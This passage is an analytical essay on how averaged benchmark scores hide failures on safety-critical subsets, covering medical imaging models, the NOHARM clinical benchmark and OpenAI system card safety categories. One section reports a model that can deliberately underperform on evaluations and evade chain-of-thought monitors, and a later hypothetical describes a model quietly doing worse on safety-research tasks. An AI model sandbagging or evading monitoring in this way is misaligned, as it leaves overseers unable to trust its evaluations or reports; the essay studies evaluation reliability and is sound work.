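Testing the models separately on asthma patients would not have exposed the danger. The test records came from the same hospitals as the training records, so a model that rated these patients as low-risk would have scored well on them, and correcting that rating would have lowered its score. The problem was that the models predicted death under the usual treatment.

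This is not a measured ranking reversal, because Caruana and colleagues give no error rates for asthma patients and the researchers only inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule. Logistic regression had learned it too, but people could see and change its weight on asthma. The researchers knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as removing asthma from the data. They rejected the networks because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about, perhaps one that rated pregnant women as low risk because they too received prompt care.

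That worry was reasonable, because when Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients, it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. They suspect this reflects earlier or more aggressive care. The new model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data, so a readable model did not have to be less accurate. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), Caruana pointed out that the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care that patients actually receive, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

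### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, and then labelled which test cases had drains to measure the difference in performance.

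| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |

They use *hidden stratification* to mean that a class contains unlabelled subsets, which can differ in how well a model handles them. Here the model uses the drain as a shortcut, like the background in the Waterbirds photographs. The gap in AUROC is better evidence than the gap in precision, because precision depends on prevalence and there were only a quarter as many cases without drains as with them.

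The cases without drains matter more because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. A drain also means a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Software that moves urgent X-rays to the front of the queue needs to find the patients nobody has treated yet, but four-fifths of the positive cases behind the headline score had already received treatment.

This is a weak slice rather than a ranking reversal, because it involves only one model. Another model with a lower overall AUROC might do even worse on untreated patients. Not every weak slice is dangerous, either. On a set of limb X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. They thought this gap was unlikely to affect patients, because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

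Drains can also distort comparisons between other groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) compared how well a model detected pneumothorax in men and women. The difference was statistically significant in the original data (p < 0.001), but not when the researchers balanced the share of patients with drains (p > 0.1). An auditor who looked only at sex would have missed that drains were a large part of the cause.

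In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that image classifiers were more likely to miss abnormalities that appear as architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. The association remained after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age.

### A hip-fracture detector and five radiologists

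Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested a hip-fracture detector and five radiologists on the same 400 X-rays from an emergency department in Adelaide, half of which showed a fracture. The model had an AUROC of 0.994 and the radiologists 0.969. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm. It had higher recall and a lower false-positive rate than any doctor in the study.

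The scoring method accounts for part of the model's lead. Radiologists could answer that a fracture was likely but needed further imaging, and in the main analysis, the researchers counted this answer as a failure to detect the fracture. When they counted uncertain answers as fractures instead, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985, which cut the model's lead from 0.025 to 0.009.

The researchers then audited the model by dividing the fractures according to how far the broken bone had moved.

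| Displacement | Fractures | Model's AUROC | Radiologists' AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mild | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderate | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severe | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

The ranking reverses on subtle fractures, which could well be a safety-critical slice. For up to a tenth of patients with a suspected hip fracture, the first X-ray is inconclusive and doctors order further imaging. That imaging finds a fracture in about a third of these patients. Subtle fractures are the main reason the first X-ray is inconclusive, and late diagnosis can increase the risk of death. But nine fractures are too few to establish a reversal. If the model had ranked one of them above 32 more of the 200 healthy hips, it would have matched the radiologists. The researchers examined these subgroups to look for possible problems and ran no significance tests on them.

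The audit also found that the model missed one clearly displaced fracture, an error a person would be unlikely to make. This miss does not show a general weakness on obvious fractures, since the model beat the radiologists on the severely displaced group. An AUROC of 1.000 does not rule out such a miss, because a miss depends on the decision threshold and AUROC does not.

Abnormal bones were a larger concern. The model was wrong on three of six hips with Paget's disease, which disrupts bone structure, or other severe abnormalities, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% on the whole test. Without the radiologists' results for the same six hips, this shows poor performance on a very small subgroup, but not a reversal.

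The most serious problem appeared on 81 X-rays from a second hospital, Stanford. The model's AUROC was still 0.980, but at the original threshold its recall fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so it missed ten of 40 fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered this low enough to make the system unusable there. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 brought recall back to about 97%, with a false-positive rate of about 12%. As with the guardrail probes, the AUROC stayed stable and did not reveal that the fixed threshold had failed. The five radiologists did not read the Stanford images, so it is unknown whether they would have beaten the model on them.

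### NOHARM and the cost of leaving something out

Finding a disease is only part of medical care, and a language model that gives advice can also do harm by recommending the wrong treatment or omitting the right one. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark to measure both. They updated it in 2026, and the latest version works as follows:

1. The team chose 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, with ten questions from each of ten specialties.
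2. Eight language models suggested good and bad responses to each question. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug.
3. Three physicians rated each action, giving 12,747 ratings. They judged whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and how badly a patient could suffer if a doctor took the action or failed to take it.
4. The team wrote ten variations of each case, which brought the total to 1,100 tasks.
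5. Each system under test writes a plan for the patient, and an AI grader compares the plan with the physicians' ratings.

In one example, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue treatment after a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and contacting her oncologist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with it, but more slowly and with other drugs to prevent a reaction. The team presents Gemini's plan as the weaker one.

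The main score is an F1 that weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. Suppose a case calls for 13 actions, and omitting one could do severe harm, omitting either of two others could do moderate harm, and omitting any of the remaining ten could do mild harm. A plan that leaves out only the most critical action includes 92% of the actions, but its weighted recall is 26/50, or 52%. A plan that includes only the three most important actions includes 23% of them, but its weighted recall is 80%. The second plan therefore ranks higher on weighted recall, although the first includes more of the actions.

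Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for a reference program that always does nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors on this benchmark, and their share was higher among weaker systems. A model that says little and avoids risky suggestions may therefore look safe to a reader even when its omissions could cause severe harm.

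In the first version of NOHARM, which covered 31 models, OpenAI's o4-mini did worse than doing nothing by number of severe errors but better by number of cases affected. It made 39.9 severe errors per 100 cases, compared with 29 for doing nothing. But no model made a severe error in more than about 22% of cases, compared with 29% for doing nothing. The two measures differ because the weakest models made several severe errors in the same cases.

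The severity weights are also open to question. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights at which small changes barely altered the models' ranking. That stability doesn't establish that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Clinicians who would set the ratio at 100 could rank the models differently.

The severity ratings reflect what experts expected to happen, not what happened to patients. A harm counted as severe only if all three raters agreed, which guards against one alarmist rater but may leave out some real dangers. The raters largely agreed on which actions were appropriate, though their views may reflect the habits of academic hospitals. Replacing them with AI models would bring other problems. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) had five models score the harm in medical answers that one of the five had written. One model's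 social harm scores were about twice the panel's average, and another's factual harm scores were 0.4 times the average.

The 1,100 tasks also provide less information than 1,100 independent cases would, because a system tends to perform similarly on all variations of a case. Wu and colleagues put the correlation within a case at 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 tasks per case, the benchmark is about as informative as 116 to 183 independent cases. They account for this in their confidence intervals and caution that the harm rates describe this set of cases, not how often harm occurs in clinics.

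NOHARM uses real cases but gives the systems only a short written version of each. They can't examine the patient or look through the medical record, and reviewers changed the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of cases. The questions come from outpatient care, and most are not urgent. NOHARM can show which systems give dangerous advice about ordinary referrals, but not which one an emergency department should choose.

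### Do medical exams predict safe advice?

A buyer could rely on exam scores if they ranked models in the same order as NOHARM. Wu and colleagues compared models' results on the first version of NOHARM with their results on five other tests. The safety score, which measured how well a model avoided harm, weighted by severity, had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Under the formula for random pairs, the safety ranking would disagree with the ranking from each of these tests on 28% to 29% of pairs of models.

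The safety score did not correlate significantly with scores on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. MedQA scores did correlate with *restraint*, the share of a model's recommendations that experts considered appropriate rather than debatable (r = 0.51). But no outside test correlated significantly with *completeness*, the share of cases in which a model recommended every action whose omission could do at least moderate harm. MedQA may therefore be a poor guide to harmful omissions, the most common kind of severe error, though about 30 models may be too few to detect a moderate correlation.

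Two systems can rank in opposite orders on restraint and completeness. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest restraint of any single model, 69.3%, and the lowest completeness, 28.2%. LiSA 1.0, a clinical tool from the medical publisher AMBOSS that looks up medical sources before answering, had the highest completeness, 67.1%. A buyer who cared most about avoiding debatable advice would choose o3-mini, while one worried about missed tests would choose LiSA. This reversal is between two metrics on the same cases, not between the headline score and the score on a subset of the cases.

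The 2026 version drops the comparisons with other tests, so the correlations describe models from 2025 under an earlier scoring method. It ranks four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources above the best general-purpose models. A study in *Nature Medicine* found that general-purpose models scored higher than clinical tools on other tests, as Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that doctors use to look up evidence. On licensing-exam questions Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

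The two studies together are not enough evidence to conclude that general models know more medicine and specialised tools give safer advice. The first version of NOHARM tested the specialised tools LiSA and Glass Health, because they were the only two of seven companies' products with the necessary access, and neither was in the *Nature Medicine* comparison. In that version of NOHARM, LiSA made 11.9 severe errors per 100 cases and GPT-5 made 14.5, as listed in PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, but Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as LiSA, with 11.8. A fair test would run the same products on both benchmarks.

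The *Nature Medicine* result is disputed. In the published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer of the first draft found "fundamental flaws" in the study's design and conclusions. Reviewers also warned that the test questions might have been in the general models' training data. Oermann's team responded by adding 100 real questions from physicians. Doctors ranked the answers without knowing which system had written each one, and the general models again came out ahead. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who was not involved, told Spichak that the general models' fluent style would give them an advantage in such a ranking. A later preprint put OpenEvidence ahead, but the company helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors who judged the answers.

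None of these studies measured patient outcomes. Wu and colleagues came closest to clinical use with a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases with and without AI help. The plans written with AI help had less potential for harm, but they were for patients whom other doctors had already treated.

### A reversal on collapsed lungs

The strongest evidence of a ranking reversal comes from a much simpler test in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026). Five openly available models answered yes-or-no questions about X-rays from ChestX-ray14. The 6,048 questions were split equally among seven findings, and the correct answer was "yes" for half of those on each finding. The two best models were MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B. Kale and Bajwa then repeated the pneumothorax test on SIIM-ACR, a separate dataset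 in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung.

| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all seven findings | 69.8% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, pneumothorax questions | 66.3% | 76.7% |
| Pneumothorax recall | 37.7% | 67.1% |
| Pneumothorax false-positive rate | 5.1% | 13.7% |
| SIIM-ACR recall | 47.0% | 86.1% |
| SIIM-ACR false-positive rate | 4.9% | 25.0% |

The false-positive rates in the fourth row follow from the accuracy and recall above them. MedGemma scores 7.8 points higher than Lingshu overall but 10.4 points lower on pneumothorax, and Lingshu's recall is also much higher on the second dataset. The gap extends beyond small, easily missed cases. Among the third of SIIM-ACR cases with the largest affected area, MedGemma found 55% and Lingshu found 83%. Unlike the X-rays that OODSelect picked out by search, the pneumothorax cases share a named condition that a hospital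 can test for.

Pneumothorax accounts for a seventh of the questions, so rarity did not cause this reversal. The average hid it because MedGemma was about 11 points more accurate across the other six findings. A lower threshold for answering "yes" would help MedGemma catch more cases but probably would not close the gap. When Kale and Bajwa ranked the ChestX-ray14 cases by how strongly each model favoured "yes", Lingshu's AUROC was still higher, at 0.841 to MedGemma's 0.795.

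Lingshu's higher accuracy on the slice depends on the slice's unnaturally high share of positive cases. With these recall and false-positive rates, MedGemma would be more accurate on pneumothorax questions if fewer than about 23% of patients had one, or 34% using the SIIM-ACR rates. Lingshu would still find far more collapsed lungs, but if 1% of patients had a pneumothorax, it would also raise 29 to 51 extra false alarms for each extra case it caught. A hospital might accept that where a radiologist can check a flagged image in seconds, but not where each alarm leads to a CT scan.

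Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered "no" to all 864 pneumothorax questions, often with a fluent description of healthy lungs. Their overall scores partly reflected this weakness, since both were close to chance, at 53.4% and 51.8%. A version of Qwen with ten times as many parameters still found only 4% of the collapsed lungs. The failure may not be one of perception, because on SIIM-ACR a probe reading the smaller Qwen model's internal activity separated positive from negative cases with an AUROC of 0.72, although the model itself never answered "yes".

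The comparison does not show whether Lingshu is better at finding the patients in most danger. When Kale and Bajwa used models to look for drains in 150 of the positive ChestX-ray14 images, the models reported a drain in slightly more than half of them. The radiologists' outlines in SIIM-ACR confirm that a collapsed lung is visible, but a lung can still be collapsed after a doctor has inserted a drain. A hospital choosing between the two models for triage would need to compare their recall on X-rays without drains.

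## What do language-model safety scores hide?

A safety score for a language model is usually the share of risky prompts to which the model gave an acceptable reply. The prompts range from requests for copyrighted lyrics to conversations about suicide, so a model can improve overall while getting worse on the most serious hazards. OpenAI's published results contain a few apparent examples, but they are hard to assess because the company doesn't say how many prompts it used in each category.

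### From prompts to a score

Most safety tests follow the same steps:

1. Researchers collect prompts and sort them into hazard categories, such as self-harm, hate and cybercrime.
2. The model replies to each prompt.
3. A judge, often another language model, labels each reply safe or unsafe under a written policy.
4. The researchers calculate the share of safe replies in each category.
5. They average the results, either over all prompts (*pooling*) or over categories, with equal weight for each.

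*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes taking a simple average of such labels as common practice in safety benchmarks. OpenAI also uses language models as graders, and its main metric is the share of replies that don't break its policies. With yes-or-no labels, a mildly bad reply lowers the score as much as a dangerous one, whereas NOHARM gives severe errors more weight.

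The choice between pooling and equal weighting can decide which model ranks first. Suppose two models have these shares of safe replies:

| Category | Prompts | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 600 | 95% | 90% |
| Harassment | 300 | 90% | 90% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 70% | 90% |
| Average over prompts | 1,000 | 91% | 90% |
| Average over categories | | 85% | 90% |

Pooling favours X because 60% of the prompts are about copyright. Weighting the categories equally raises self-harm from a tenth of the score to a third, which puts Y ahead. But under equal weighting, a serious category counts for less as the number of categories grows. With 13 categories, a rise of just over half a point in each of the other 12 hides a six-point fall in the self-harm score.

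HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests, has 100 about copyright and 56 about chemical and biological harm (Zhang, 2026, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*). In a pooled score, a ten-point improvement on copyright requests therefore offsets an 18-point decline on chemical and biological ones.

The same problem affects a comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI states that GPT-5.3 Instant scores above GPT-5.1 Instant on average, but does not give the weights. With equal weight for the eight categories in the main table, GPT-5.3 scores 90.5% and GPT-5.1 scores 90.9%. Adding three tests based on simulated conversations puts GPT-5.3 ahead, at 92.1% to 89.9%.

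Pooling could also put GPT-5.3 ahead on the original eight categories. GPT-5.3 gained 26.5 points on requests for help with nonviolent crime and lost points on most of the others. It would lead if nonviolent crime made up more than about 13.8% of the prompts, instead of the 12.5% that equal weighting implies, and the other categories shared the rest equally.

*BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) includes enough detail to calculate both kinds of average. It tests whether six language models can tell if an operation, such as connecting a 9-volt supply, is safe for a particular circuit board. The 298 scenarios fall into six families, and a model can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient information". The results below are for models that received the manufacturer's limits and had to explain their reasoning in four steps.

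| | Average over scenarios | Average over families |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 65.0% |
| Always answering "unsafe" | 48.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 46.3% | 36.3% |

The six models rank in the same order under both averages, though Gemma-3-12B's lead over Qwen3-4B shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.6. But a constant answer of "unsafe" beats Gemma-3-1B only when the scores are pooled. As in R-Judge, this answer does well because the test contains many unsafe cases.

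### A weak slice without a reversal

In 41 of the BoardSafety scenarios, a detail needed to judge the operation is missing, so the right answer is "insufficient information". Gemma-3-12B, the best model overall, gave that answer in eight of them (19.5%). The sample is small, but the entire 95% confidence interval, about 10% to 34%, is far below the model's overall accuracy of 69%.

The other five models did worse on these scenarios, and the order matches the overall order except that the bottom two tie at zero, so this is a weak slice rather than a ranking reversal. A buyer could not fix the problem by choosing another of the six. None of them answered "insufficient information" in more than 4% of all scenarios, although that was the correct answer in 13.8%. All six are small open models, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

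Llama-3.2-3B identified more clear violations of a board's limits than Gemma-3-12B, 95 of 113 compared with 87, although Gemma's overall accuracy was about 20 points higher. But Llama gave the right answer for only 22 of the 82 operations in the two families that are always safe, compared with Gemma's 66. It made 44 more errors on safe operations and caught eight more violations, or 5.5 extra errors for each extra violation caught. Someone with an expensive board might accept that, but a model that always answered "unsafe" would catch all 113 violations.

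### Falls within OpenAI's averages

OpenAI's system cards give each category's share of safe replies on difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly. The averages below are calculated from those shares, with each category weighted equally.

| Old and new model | Average | Category that fell | Safe replies in that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant (October 2025) to GPT-5.1 Instant | 91.0% to 92.2% | Mental health | 94.4% to 88.3% |
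| GPT-5 Instant (October 2025) to GPT-5.1 Instant | 91.0% to 92.2% | Emotional reliance | 98.6% to 94.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update to June update (2026) | 94.2% to 94.2% | Sexual content involving minors | 99.1% to 93.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.1 Thinking | 88.5% to 88.3% | Instructions for self-harm | 97.9% to 95.0% |

The figures for the GPT-5.1 models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). On the mental health test, which covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, GPT-5.1 Instant gave unsafe replies 11.7% of the time, about twice the earlier model's 5.6%. Its average score still rose, helped by gains of about nine points each on hate and harassment. Taken at face value, this is a ranking reversal on safety-critical cases. Scores in the two self-harm categories in the same table rose slightly.

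Among the Thinking models, the newer one did worse in ten of 13 categories, but its average fell by only 0.2 points because its mental health score rose from 46.6% to 68.4%. The average also leaves out self-harm prompts that included images, where safe replies dropped from 97.6% to 93.6%. OpenAI described that drop as a regression and said it was working on improvements.

The May and June figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT. From May to June, the rate of unsafe replies about minors rose from 0.9% to 6.1%, while a 6.2-point gain on self-harm helped keep the average steady. The card includes no significance test for this change.

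In long conversations with simulated users about self-harm, the reported share of safe messages fell from 96.7% for the June update to 90.1% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. The average over the eight main safety categories also fell, from 94.2% to 92.2%, so a buyer who checked it would have had some warning. A buyer who looked only at health scores would have seen an improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol beat the original GPT-5.5 Instant on all four versions of HealthBench.

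The result also depends on which predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol is compared with. The original GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, scored 83.9% on the simulated self-harm conversations, so GPT-5.6 Sol was safer on them than the May version but less safe than the June version.

An overall HealthBench score can hide a decline on emergencies. Between GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, the score on the criteria that physicians agreed on fell only from 95.8% to 95.3%. Within those criteria, OpenAI found that the emergency triage score fell 10.1 points, especially for judging when to ask for more context before referring someone. Gains elsewhere, including 4.4 points for asking about missing information, kept the overall change small.

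### How much can these falls prove?

None of these cards gives the number of conversations in each safety category, but every extremism score in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August card matches a whole number of safe replies out of 53. If the test had 53 conversations, each was worth 1.9 points, and the fall from 94.3% to 90.6% between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol came from two conversations.

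The significance tests in the GPT-5.5 card also suggest that some categories contain few prompts. The tests compare two models on the same prompts and use only those where the models' results differ. A 7.7-point fall on hate was not statistically significant, but a 5.1-point fall on sexual content was.

Some differences change direction when OpenAI repeats the tests. In the March 2026 card, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 78.1% on graphic violence, against 88.9% for GPT-5.1 Instant. In the May card, GPT-5.3 Instant scored slightly higher, at 86.7% against 84.4%. OpenAI first reported that safe replies on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5% between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, but its November figures for the same versions showed a rise from 92.2% to 97.8%.

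Scores from different cards are not directly comparable either, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and datasets. GPT-5.1 Instant's score for nonviolent crime was 85.3% in November 2025, 65.6% in March 2026 and 90.7% in May. A buyer should therefore compare two models within one card, as the table above does.

Results from real use are weaker evidence for these cases. Early measurements on live traffic suggested, with low statistical confidence, that GPT-5.1 Instant's mental health replies had improved slightly. OpenAI also saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with users. But bad replies in such conversations are very rare, so a live test could easily miss a real decline in quality, while a difficult offline test could exaggerate one.

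No comparable pair with published figures has turned up in system cards from Anthropic or Google. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's behaviour in longer conversations as in line with Opus 4.8's, but notes that Opus 5's replies are longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. This may be a weakness in one kind of conversation, but comparing the two models there would require a separate rate for each.

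### Problems that the usual categories miss

A breakdown by category helps only if the test includes the right categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

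The same card reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes down before answering. Astra has more control over this reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected. It could also sometimes evade them when asked to carry out sabotage.

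Astra ranks above Sol on the safety evaluations but below it on ease of monitoring. These rankings come from two separate measures, not from a headline score and one part of it. OpenAI notes that the evidence on monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Even so, a company that relies on monitoring to catch bad behaviour could not learn of this weakness from scores by hazard category.

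Hazard categories would also miss a model that does worse work on one subject. Suppose a company gives two models 200 coding tasks and describes half of them as safety research. Model P completes 60 of the ordinary tasks and 40 of the safety tasks, while model Q completes 45 of each. P leads overall, by 100 tasks to 90, but the ranking reverses on safety research. If Q completed only 35 of each, P would still do worse on safety tasks than on ordinary ones, but it would be the better choice for both.

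To test for such a gap, the company would need matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. Otherwise, the model might do worse on the safety tasks because they are harder. The gap would do more damage if P's reports concealed it, because researchers might conclude that a safety method had failed when the model had not properly tried it.

### Averages of whole benchmarks

Leaderboards often average several benchmarks, which adds another choice of weights. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 systems on how well they detect unsafe behaviour by AI agents. Their overall score is the unweighted average of F1 on six benchmarks, multiplied by 100. Their own model, RePolicy-4B, has the highest average, 88.2, and scores 82.2 on R-Judge. Qwen3.6-Plus averages 66.6 but has the highest R-Judge score, 90.8. A buyer whose agents do the kind of work R-Judge covers could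 reasonably prefer Qwen3.6-Plus.

One of the six benchmarks, AgentHazard, contains only unsafe records, so it cannot measure false alarms, and a program that flags everything would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by about one point on the six-benchmark average. Without AgentHazard, GPT-5.4 leads by 0.06 points, which is nearly a tie.

In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) examined what leaderboards reward by adding imaginary models to one that compares 27 models on 51 tabular datasets. An imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset ranked first overall by average rank and by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head wins. Another came first on some datasets and last on the rest. Even when it came first on more than half of the datasets, it missed the top ten on four of the five main metrics.

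These results come from prediction tasks and do not measure safety. When comparing models on safety, a buyer may want a score that penalizes failing badly on some datasets. But ranks ignore the size of differences, so a model that comes last on self-harm by 0.1 points receives the same rank as one that comes last by 20. The aggregate also gives every dataset equal weight, regardless of how much harm errors on it would cause.

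When nearly every model scores close to the maximum, small differences decide the order. On Anthropic Red Team, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models have safety scores above 95%, meaning each of them gave fewer than 50 unsafe replies. Spagliardi and colleagues separate these models by giving more weight to prompts that distinguish safer models from less safe ones. They can also closely reproduce the full ranking with at least 80% fewer prompts on most of their benchmarks by choosing informative prompts for each model. This saves money, but a shorter test that reproduces the overall ranking will also hide any safety-critical cases where that ranking is reversed.

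### Do rankings survive a change of test settings?

A reversal on a slice means little if a different prompt template would reverse the overall ranking as well. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested three open models of similar size, Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5, on five benchmarks. They varied four things:

- the wording of the instructions (four templates);
- how the model chose its words, from always taking the likeliest one to more random sampling (three options);
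- the number of worked examples in the prompt (zero, three or five);
- how the tester scored the answer, by reading the model's text or by comparing the probabilities it gave to fixed options.

Not every combination is possible, which leaves 48 settings for four of the benchmarks and 12 for the fifth. For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the settings that favoured each model and divided the smaller count by the total. A result of 0% means the order never reverses, and the maximum is 50%. The table gives the figure for the least stable pair.

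| Benchmark | Subject | Settings that reverse the usual order | Same, when reading the text only | Orders of the three models seen (of six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 47.9% | 36.1% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 25.0% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate | 35.4% | 36.1% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 29.2% | 36.1% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | Not possible | 3 |

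On XSTest, a tester could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the settings. The two scoring methods measure somewhat different things, but reversals remained when the team used only one of them. When the team used only the settings with the strongest precedent in existing tests, reversals remained on four of the five benchmarks, and the fifth, CrowS-Pairs, became stable.

The count includes reversals of any size. Each test has about 295 questions, so one answer changes a score by about a third of a point and can reverse the order of two nearly equal models. The three models have seven to nine billion parameters, and the team compressed them to run on consumer hardware. None of the benchmarks covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Li and colleagues do not extend their findings to larger models, which may differ more clearly from one another.

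Scores also depend on the testing software. The team ran one of the models through three popular testing packages with nominally the same settings, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages measure different things under the same benchmark name, so a buyer can't meaningfully compare scores from different packages.

### Do they survive a change of judge?

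In Zhang's study, rewording the judge's instructions changed the scores a great deal but usually didn't change the models' ranking. Zhang collected replies from six models to all 400 HarmBench requests, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same replies under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm.

| Model | Lowest share of harmful replies | Highest share of harmful replies |
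|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from rewording instructions that had the same structure and tone. But the models ranked in nearly the same order under every version. Zhang measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The average was 0.89, which means two rankings disagreed on slightly less than one of the 15 pairs on average. DeepSeek always came last, while GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 sometimes changed places.

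The order is stable only when the same judge scores every model. If one laboratory tested DeepSeek with the most lenient instructions and another tested GLM-5 with the strictest, DeepSeek would appear twice as safe, with 13.3% harmful replies compared with 26.6% for GLM-5. Changing the judge model also makes the order less stable. In a second experiment with three different judges, the average tau fell to 0.74, which means about two of the 15 pairs of models switched order.

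The share of replies judged harmful varied by 39.6 points on copyright, 4.3 on chemical and biological harm, and zero on harassment. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it could account for about ten of the 12 points of variation in the six models' average rate. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrased song lyric is harmful. For a buyer worried about weapons, the chemical and biological rate is steadier than the headline score, though 4.3 points is still large compared with that category's average rate of 5.5%.

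Zhang had no human labels showing which instructions were right, and the judge was itself one of the six models under test. Each model answered each request only once, so the study does not show how much the ranking would change if the models answered again.

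## Can picking out the critical cases create a false reversal?

Testers who choose cases by how they turned out can make a good model look worse than a bad one. Meteorologists and statisticians spent much of 2026 arguing over whether this had happened with AI weather forecasts. One team found that AI models did better than a physics-based model on average but worse on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Others then found that AI models did better on record heat, and attributed much of the disagreement to how researchers choose and score the cases.

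### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

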